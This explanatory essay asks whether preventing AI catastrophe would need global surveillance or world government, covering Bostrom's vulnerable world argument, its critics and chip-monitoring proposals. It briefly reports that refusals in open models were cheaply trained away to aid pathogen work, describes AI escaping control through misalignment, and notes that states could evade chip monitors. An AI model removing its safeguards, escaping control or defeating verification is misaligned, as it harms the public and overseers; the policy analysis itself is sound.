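# Would preventing AI catastrophe require global surveillance or world government?

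## Bostrom's argument for preventive policing and global governance

Many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a civilization-scale catastrophe, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse or in a contest between states. People disagree about how much power it would take to stop whoever was about to cause one. Some argue that states would have to watch their populations closely and accept an authority above themselves. Others think such an authority would be more dangerous than the technology. Much of the modern debate starts from an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who for many years directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The argument concerns inventions in general, and AI is one case among several.

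The dispute often confuses three different ideas. Global governance is any arrangement that reliably settles problems between states, and a treaty body with inspectors can be enough. A world government is a single authority that makes and enforces law over all states. Someone can therefore favor a strict AI treaty without favoring a world government. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but so would some things that voters wouldn't recognize as governments, such as a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could count if it spread everywhere and people found it in their interest to follow and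 enforce it. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races. But if one turned bad, there would be no rival state to overtake it, and its subjects would have nowhere to emigrate to.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and could not uninvent one if it did.

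Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind the atomic bomb. Building a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not then have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the excluded students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it for themselves. The police could never collect all the glass, metal and batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities burn, and a harsh police state then enforces a life without glass or electricity.

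Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for the present world order. This condition has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing what more than 99% of the population condemns. Second, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

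Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. By comparison, the two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by 15% at most. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted a level of harm at which even people who distrust surveillance or prize national sovereignty might reconsider.

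### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

In a Type 1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. Bostrom's model case is "easy nukes." The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen that kills billions in that time, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

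In a Type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a Cold War in which missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect, so whichever side fires first survives. Fear of the other side is enough to make either government strike, even if neither is mad or wicked.

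In Type 2b, a great many actors each gain a little by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so ordinary driving and farming heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.

In a Type 0 case, a technology carries a hidden risk, and people devastate civilization by accident. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet, an outcome physicists consider extremely unlikely. The disaster must come from bad luck and not from rivalry, so the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, because they had judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. If they saw the risk and continued because they feared an enemy would get there first, the case belongs under Type 2a.

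### Why policing and governance remain

Bostrom argues by elimination. In his account, devastation follows only if technology keeps advancing, motives stay diverse, and both policing and global governance stay weak, so changing any of these might in principle avert it.

Stopping technological development altogether would require ending nearly all invention worldwide, which Bostrom considers unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. Selective restraint is more sensible. Under his principle of differential technological development, researchers and funders slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. They might, for instance, choose not to develop laser methods that would make uranium easier to enrich. This delays the danger, but it does not help where destruction keeps its advantage over defense indefinitely.

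Changing people's motives does even less against Type 1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the next black ball would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. The number of willing destroyers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain across several powers of ten, and halving the number who exist is a change of only 0.3 of one power (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, the risk falls by 10%, and if it spans six, by 5%.

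Changing people's motives would also do little about Type 2b, but for a different reason. Suppose an invention saves each user some fraction of their income but ruins the world once half of humanity adopts it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2%, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving happened to fall between those two figures. Motives matter most in Type 2a, where a shift in a few governments could be decisive. The "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming between two states with relations like those of Finland and Sweden.

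The remaining options are preventive policing, for dangers that come from individuals, and global governance, for dangers that come from states. Some dangers call for both. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom likens such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries would want the means to compel it to monitor its citizens, so the argument about policing also becomes one about authority over states.

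The authority needs to make states cooperate only on preventing great-power wars, preventing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and controlling the development of potential black balls. It does not have to be a world government. Bostrom notes that one superpower would in theory do just as well if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency.

### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

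To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI interprets the wearer's hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and humans and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

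Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover all of humanity for less than 1% of world GDP. Whether that was true in 2019 depends on how one measures GDP. Covering some 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion, which is less than 1% only if world GDP was above $108 trillion. At market exchange rates, it was lower. Statistics Times' *World GDP* gives a World Bank figure of $92.8 trillion for 2023, in 2015 dollars, and the system would cost nearly 1.2% of even that later total. The claim does hold at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poor countries and yields a much larger total. By 2026, growth and inflation have made the claim true on either measure. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026* reproduces an International Monetary Fund projection of $123.6 trillion at market rates, and $140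 for each of roughly 8.3 billion people is 0.94% of that.

The $140 figure is a supposition, which matters much more than the gap between 0.9 and 1.2%. Bostrom does not estimate the cost of the devices, the data centers or the officers' wages. A world average also hides how the burden would vary between countries. Where income per head is $1,000 a year, the tags would take 14% of national income. A system that must catch every plotter could not leave that country out, so someone richer would have to pay for surveillance there.

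### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to adopt such measures after a black ball comes into view. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning, for example if a laboratory published a result and a popular blogger worked out how anybody could use it for mass killing. The warning might never come if people deny the danger, or if governments cannot explain it without revealing the method.

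One way around this is to build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom himself calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could activate it. He replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before it operates, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in a panic. The second reply is speculative, and a panicking government would also find the standby system ready for use. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system that suppresses catastrophic risks under very strong guarantees of liberty. He has no design, but he thinks the field is underexplored, since past surveillance systems mostly served the regimes that built them.

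Bostrom told Cherwell, a student newspaper at Oxford, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", though readers often take him to be recommending the Panopticon. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says almost nothing about the drawbacks of policing and global governance and gives no overall verdict on them. He argues that the hypothesis is one reason to favor them, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. In practice he would start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs a DNA synthesis machine at home. But he warns that these measures cover only some scenarios, and that stronger policing and global governance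 may be the only general protection.

### Which type is AI?

Bostrom says little about AI in the paper, but one of his notes describes a race to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. He classes this as Type 2a. The dangerous actors are a handful of companies and governments, none of which wants a disaster, and surveilling everyone else does nothing to slow them down. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance helps with Type 2a dangers in general. It might make arms treaties easier to verify, but it might equally make things worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

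In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main threat from superintelligence is what it would help people discover, especially "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most of humanity. Making any single AI system refuse dangerous requests does not solve this, because other people can remove the refusals or build systems without them. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) expects the same of AI models trained on genomes. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded all viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that anyone could train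 it on the missing viruses. These examples are good evidence that safeguards on open models are cheap to remove, but weaker evidence that an amateur could then make a pathogen, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. If AI comes to supply that skill, it becomes a Type 1 danger, or at least a way to find Type 1 dangers.

An AI system that escapes human control fits neither description neatly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) attributes such an escape to malfunction or to misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and neither requires a malicious person. The case resembles Type 0, but only if the developers would have deployed the system even if they had no competitor. If they hurried because of a competitor, Bostrom's own condition makes it Type 2a. The distinction matters because a treaty can remove the pressure of a race but cannot correct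 a mistake that all the parties share. Correcting such a mistake requires better testing and more caution from the developers.

Whether preventing an AI catastrophe would take global surveillance depends on who could cause one. If only a few organizations can build the dangerous systems, states need to watch those organizations, and an enforceable agreement among a few governments might be enough. If almost anyone can build such a system, or use an existing one for mass destruction, Bostrom's elimination argument applies in full, and it leads to close monitoring of individuals everywhere and to some power that can compel reluctant states. AI could move from the first case to the second. Bostrom observes that a black-ball technology may at first require special equipment and take years to come within reach of an average person. Training the most capable AI takes enormous amounts of compute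 (processing power), which keeps the number of developers small. Falling costs would let more people build such systems, and a developer who published a trained model would make it available to many people at once. On this view, restraining a few developers early is more valuable because it postpones the point at which only mass surveillance would work.

### Objections to the premises

The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or computers, as technologists often claim. He quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality through history. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Lethality rose faster than exponentially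 up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon and an AK-47 rifle are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

This is evidence against the view that the world is already sliding steadily toward "easy nukes". It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because a black ball would break the trend, as the atomic bomb did. But a hypothesis that is compatible with any trend is hard to test, and Nielsen concedes that this one is not testable in the usual sense, since it concerns all possible future technologies. He thinks that past surprises can still make it more or less plausible, and he offers an imaginary one. Picture a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark,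 any of them can set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The story shows that never having met a danger is poor evidence of safety, though it cannot show that a similar danger exists on Earth. He now thinks that people should ask how vulnerable the world is, and treat vulnerability as a matter of degree that changes with technology and institutions.

Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and Hanson suspects that extreme scenarios make bad policy in the same way. He argues that for every unlikely disaster more governance would prevent, someone can imagine another it would cause, and that weighing the two is very hard. Bostrom looked for unfamiliar benefits of governance but passed over its costs because he considered them well known. Hanson replies that governance may have unfamiliar costs too.

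In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention a blind draw, so that society can react only once the ball is out. A good mechanic can find the fault in a car with tens of thousands of parts because he has a rough map of how they depend on one another. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a similar map of possible technologies, mark the branches that lead to black balls, and avoid them. He admits in a note that Bostrom departs from the metaphor at one point, but the departure is larger than the note suggests. Bostrom gives the balls textures that hint at their color, ties some of them together with elastic, and replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors. Nielsen supports Ćirković with a different argument, that the space of possible designs is so vast that people will never invent most of them,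 so institutions have real influence over which ones appear.

A map of dangerous technologies would help, but it would not restrain anybody. In a race between states, someone would still have to keep each state from pursuing the technologies marked as dangerous, which is the Type 2a problem again. A good map would also show the apocalyptic residual which technologies to look for. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can add to the risk by spreading dangerous information. Mapping could reduce how much policing and governance have to cover, which is roughly how Ćirković presents it, as an addition to Bostrom's program.

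Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule adds people to the apocalyptic residual, so surveillance that slid into totalitarianism could create more of the people it was meant to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković relies on the novel and on scholarship about totalitarian regimes, and he doesn't estimate how many people would turn. Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that the number would have to be large to matter much. If halving the residual lowers Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. The stronger objections to such a regime concern everyone else who would have to live under it.

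## The case that world government is the greater danger

Bostrom mostly left it to his critics to discuss the drawbacks of policing and global governance. Some argue that a world state could become a tyranny that nobody could end. Others expect somebody to use fear of catastrophe to win that much power. A more political group suspects that people who warn about AI want control for themselves.

### A tyranny with no outside

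In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan warns of stable totalitarianism, a regime of total control that lasts indefinitely because no rival or revolt can end it. No such regime has existed. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from within. Caplan argues that those two changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing the lives and wealth that total control required, not because their systems had become unworkable. Stalin and Mao held power securely while their policies starved millions. After they died, Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatized Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

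Caplan thinks they lost faith largely because freer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials saw the outside world firsthand and knew people there were richer and happier. A regime can seal itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it stops borrowing ideas and falls behind rivals who may one day remove it. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

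Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make such a regime last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet public afraid. He sees secret skeptics inside the ruling party as the main threat to the regime, so he worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen them out, and about medicine that could keep one dictator alive forever. On this account, a world government is more dangerous than Bostrom's Panopticon would be in a world of many states. AI may have narrowed this difference since Caplan wrote in 2008, because a system that interprets everything officials say and write could help identify skeptics, as he feared brain scans would.

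Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries never falls, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses. He expects any world government to begin as a democracy, so the 25% is mostly the risk that it would later decay into totalitarianism.

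Caplan reports in a footnote that Bostrom disagreed with him in correspondence. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. He had also argued that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. If Caplan is wrong and one country could gain a decisive lead in AI, leaving the world divided would not prevent a global tyranny, because that country could impose one.

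*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, stresses how hard it would be to make a totalitarian regime permanent. The regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. No totalitarian state has come close. This is reassuring about conquest but less so about world government, because a tyrant who took one over would have only the second step left.

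Some of Bostrom's other critics argue that a world state could do great harm even without a tyrant at its head. To suppress dangerous inventions for centuries, it would have to stay in power for centuries, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and hold back any industry that might produce a rival. It would also want dangerous technology for itself. The Panopticon runs on AI, and Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons to deter states from breaking away. A world government might also have the power to solve a problem but lack the will. Many governments subsidize fossil fuels that they could tax, because a few organized groups gain a lot while each taxpayer loses a little. A world government could spread such costs over billions of people. Critics of drastic AI controls add that where leaders are already weakening democratic checks, those same leaders would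 run the new controls.

These are good objections to an authority with a general mandate, but they are weaker against a body that inspects a few dangerous activities while its members keep their own armies, courts and taxes. Letting states keep those powers guards against tyranny, but it also makes it easier for them to defy the body's rules.

Caplan concedes that a slight risk of totalitarianism would be worth taking if humanity could not survive without drastic measures, but he doubts that survival requires them. He argues that people usually overestimate how unbearable the problems of their own day are, and he fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will become the excuse for world government. He also qualified his own warning in a 2008 Econlib post, writing that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario and that readers who now feared for their futures were taking him too seriously.

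### Fear as the route to power

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, asks why anyone would accept a world state. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he discussed two works of fiction from the early 1900s in which the Antichrist takes over the world. Thiel uses "Antichrist" loosely, for a person or system that seeks a single world state. Neither author could explain the takeover, and in Thiel's telling the villain simply gives hypnotic speeches. He thinks nuclear weapons supplied the missing explanation, because since 1945 a leader could win absolute power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from the New Testament.

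Thiel sees the same choice in Bostrom's paper and in a 1946 film with the slogan "One world or none". He said a government would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI, and he compared the resulting state to "East Germany with no escape".

He went further in four lectures in 2025. The magazine Reason obtained recordings, and according to its *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel called the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government in order to stop science. This is unfair to at least Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom favors selective restraint and reaches no overall verdict on global governance. Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has called for a treaty against advanced AI that states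 would enforce with military force if necessary. His proposal is drastic, but it does not require a world government.

In his lectures, Thiel also pointed to tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance, which are better evidence for his thesis. Weeks after the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave American officials wide powers to track money, and financial surveillance has remained extensive. Yet eighty years of nuclear fear have not produced a world state, so fear seems to enlarge existing governments much more readily than it merges them.

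A common reply to Thiel is that he accepts Bostrom's dilemma and only ranks the outcomes differently. He judges tyranny to be the worse danger without showing that technology is safer than Bostrom supposes, and he says people should worry about tyranny more because nobody worries about it now. Neglect is a reason to give a problem more attention, but not evidence that it is worse or more likely. The reply is slightly unfair, because Thiel told Hoover that he wants a third way, in which countries keep trading and inventing but send skeptics to negotiate their treaties. He did not explain how that would stop a dangerous AI project. He also argued that halting technology is itself dangerous because people in an economy without growth fight over what there is and drift toward autocracy. That is a strong argument against stopping all technology, but a much weaker one against restricting one kind.

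### Who wants the controls?

The suspicion about motives has reached its largest audience through All-In, a podcast hosted by four technology investors. One of them, David Sacks, was President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser when the episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* came out in May 2025. In it, he said that safety campaigners had an agenda, "global AI governance", which meant control over computing hardware, safety rules, international agreements and ethical requirements. He described a tight network of the AI company Anthropic, former Biden officials, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the work on AI risk.

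Sacks accepted that AI might grow beyond human control, but thought this much less likely than China winning the AI race, which he gave perhaps a 30% chance. He thought the greatest dystopian risk was that government would use AI "to control all of us". He called this an "Orwellian future" and said it was the only one of these dangers for which he had seen tangible evidence. His evidence was that AI products had rewritten history to suit left-wing values, and that a Biden executive order had tried to build diversity policies into AI.

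Among his co-hosts, David Friedberg said that any great change leaves a vacuum, and that fear is a good way to gain the power to fill it. Chamath Palihapitiya said that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, and he asked whether people should fear overregulation or "autocomplete", a description that no longer fits AI systems. Jason Calacanis suggested that sincere believers were serving companies that hoped to be among a few approved winners.

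Critics of the episode replied that Sacks had treated several groups as one. Many supporters of chip export controls wanted to hold back China and did not necessarily care about diversity policy or world government. Sacks's examples suggest that companies and officials tried to shape what AI products say, but they do not show that limits on computing hardware were a means to that end.

Later that year Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion in funding to a small circle of donors. The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, answered that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less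 sinister" than Sacks claimed, and said that a risk is no less real because some wealthy people believe in it. Likewise, the All-In hosts have a stake in light regulation as technology investors, but they could still be right about state power.

In All-In's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), the hosts debated a papal encyclical against concentrated power in AI and discussed whether Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the company they are supposed to restrain. Two months later, after Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, the hosts debated whether the companies meant it in All-In's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026).

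Sacks also applied his argument to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the federal government half of each big AI company. In a post that Ma (2026) covered in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, Sacks warned that a government with that control could "curate reality", carry out mass surveillance and make access to services depend on approved behavior. Trump spoke favorably of public stakes in AI companies the same day, so Sacks was not simply attacking the other party. By September, Sacks was telling CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". His warning about nationalization is more persuasive than the talk of networks, but it concerns something one government could do at home, which blocking a world government would not prevent.

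Other opponents of AI controls focus less on anyone's motives than on the value of speed. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. In 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in a similar spirit that lists "existential risk" among the ideas it opposes. He now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes.

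One argument for faster technological progress uses Bostrom's urn of inventions. Suppose every black ball has an antidote in the urn, as a vaccine can be the antidote to a pathogen. If people draw many balls at once, the antidote is more likely to come out before the danger or with it. Drawing faster also shortens the wait for an antidote that comes out after the danger. The argument works only if the antidotes exist and civilization survives the wait. If an invention does its damage within a week, faster progress only makes the damage happen sooner.

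On the left, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres distrust both the accelerationists and the people who warn of doom. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. They trace these movements to eugenics and argue that dreams of a future utopia are used to excuse harm to people alive now. Torres has similarly criticized Bostrom's discussion of global surveillance, arguing that almost any intrusion looks worthwhile if trillions of future lives are at stake. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on those trillions, since most people would go to great lengths to prevent the death of 15% of those alive now. It is harder for him to answer who gets to decide. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on human extinction,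 argues that scholars should state their moral assumptions and let a wider public share in the judgment.

### Weighing the two risks

The disagreement is about how much a control regime would change the risks of catastrophe and lasting tyranny, and how bad each would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4% and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 5%. It would remove six percentage points of one risk and add four of the other, so it would be worth having if tyranny were less than 1.5 times (6/4) as bad as catastrophe.

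If the regime would raise the chance of tyranny to 10% instead of 5%, it would add nine percentage points, and it would be worth having only if tyranny is less than two-thirds as bad as catastrophe. Someone who considers the two equally bad should accept the regime at 5% and reject it at 10%. The calculation also leaves out the privacy and freedom that people would lose even if the regime never turned tyrannical, so the regime is harder to justify than this calculation implies.

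The verdict also depends on the type of catastrophe. Civilization might recover from a disaster that killed 15% of humanity, but a lasting tyranny by definition does not end. Someone who cares about the long run could therefore reasonably judge the tyranny more than 1.5 times as bad as the disaster and reject the regime even on the milder numbers. The case for the regime is much stronger if the catastrophe is human extinction, because humanity could not recover from that either. Even then, Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

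By his own estimates, going from many countries to a full world government raises the chance of lasting tyranny from 0.1% to 25%. For someone who thinks lasting tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, a world government would be worth accepting only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe over the same period by about 25 percentage points. A reduction that large is impossible if the risk is only 10%, but someone who believes devastation is nearly certain without a world government could accept one.

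### Defense without central control

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way around this trade-off. He calls it d/acc, with the "d" standing for defensive, decentralized or democratic, among other things. People would speed up technologies that protect them without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters and vaccines against pandemics, or secure software against hackers. Clean indoor air, for example, makes an engineered virus less dangerous without giving any government more control over its citizens. The idea is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin cares more about who ends up with power.

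In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer doubted that defense would be enough, because nobody can foresee every threat and destroying things usually costs less than protecting them. His example is Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, who told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles, which were cheaper than the defenses against them. Huemer says the Soviets gave up the idea, but they kept a limited system around Moscow, and a 1972 treaty capped both sides' defenses. Huemer found no better option than closely monitoring everyone, especially government officials, and he asked his readers to suggest one.

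Buterin does not rely on defense alone either. In 2025 he proposed that the world should be able, as a last resort, to cut available AI computing power drastically for a year or two. Bostrom objects more generally that nothing guarantees that each destructive invention has an affordable defense, or that the defense will arrive in time. A country might protect itself against "easy nukes" by scattering its cities across the countryside, but that would take decades, and the first bombs could go off within days.

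## Monitoring AI chips instead of people

Buterin's emergency cut would target computing hardware, as would most proposals for restraining AI without watching whole populations. Software is a poor target because anyone can copy it in seconds and keep it on an ordinary disk. AI chips are a better one because they are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power.

Very few companies can make AI chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the bus-sized machine that the most advanced factories need. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rival supply chain would probably take more than a decade to build.

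The chips are also hard to hide once they are running. By one estimate, training a leading AI system takes more than 100,000 chips working for months, and each chip draws about as much electricity as an American home. A government could put a data center inside a mountain, but running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would take about 20 tank trucks of fuel a day.

Monitoring a few chip factories and some enormous data centers is much less intrusive than Bostrom's Panopticon. It is better suited to the dangers he classes as Type 2a, which come from a few powerful actors, than to those that almost anyone could cause.

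### Checking a training run

Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for. A company could train a medical model or a hacking tool on the same machines, and the two would look identical from outside. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to tell them apart. The scheme is based on a model's weights, the billions of numbers that change during training and determine how the finished model behaves.

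First, firmware (the basic software built into a chip) occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors see only a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Nobody can work backward from the hash to the weights.

Second, the developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors choose chips at random, and for each snapshot they find, the developer must provide the matching record, again in hashed form. The two sides then jointly check that repeating the training from that record would produce those weights, and that no other valid record could have produced them. If the developer has no matching record, inspectors have reason to suspect an undeclared run.

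Third, the countries that produce chips track each one from the factory onward. Otherwise a developer could secretly buy some chips and show inspectors only the rest.

Random checks of AI chips work well because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. If a company used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips kept a trace of it, inspectors who checked 100 chips would have about a 0.6% chance of missing the run (0.95^100). If the run used only 1% of the chips, that chance would be 37%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to reduce it to 5%.

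Inspectors could learn how much compute a training run used, whether the training text included code for exploiting security flaws, or how well the model did on a test of dangerous skills, without the developer having to hand over its weights, data or settings. This is an example of structured transparency, which means giving a checker only the fact they need. A doorman, for instance, needs to know that a customer is over 18, but not the name, address and date of birth on their identity card.

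Shavit left consumer devices out of his proposal because enforcing rules on them would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. As a result, inspectors could not detect small training runs. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them all. Shavit's design still had unsolved problems, which he listed.

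### What engineers still have to build

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes six ways to detect violations. One uses security features inside the chip, as Shavit proposed. Two use equipment outside the chip: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, total power use, which inspectors can compare with the work the operator declared. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and states' own intelligence work. Each could provide evidence independently, so if a government fooled the sensors, its engineers could still report the violation.

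Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but they fail if everyone involved is loyal or frightened. The technical methods are less ready. Baker and colleagues write that many are unbuilt or untested against a serious attempt to defeat them. They expect that, until that changes, states could probably get around both the features inside chips and the equipment outside them.

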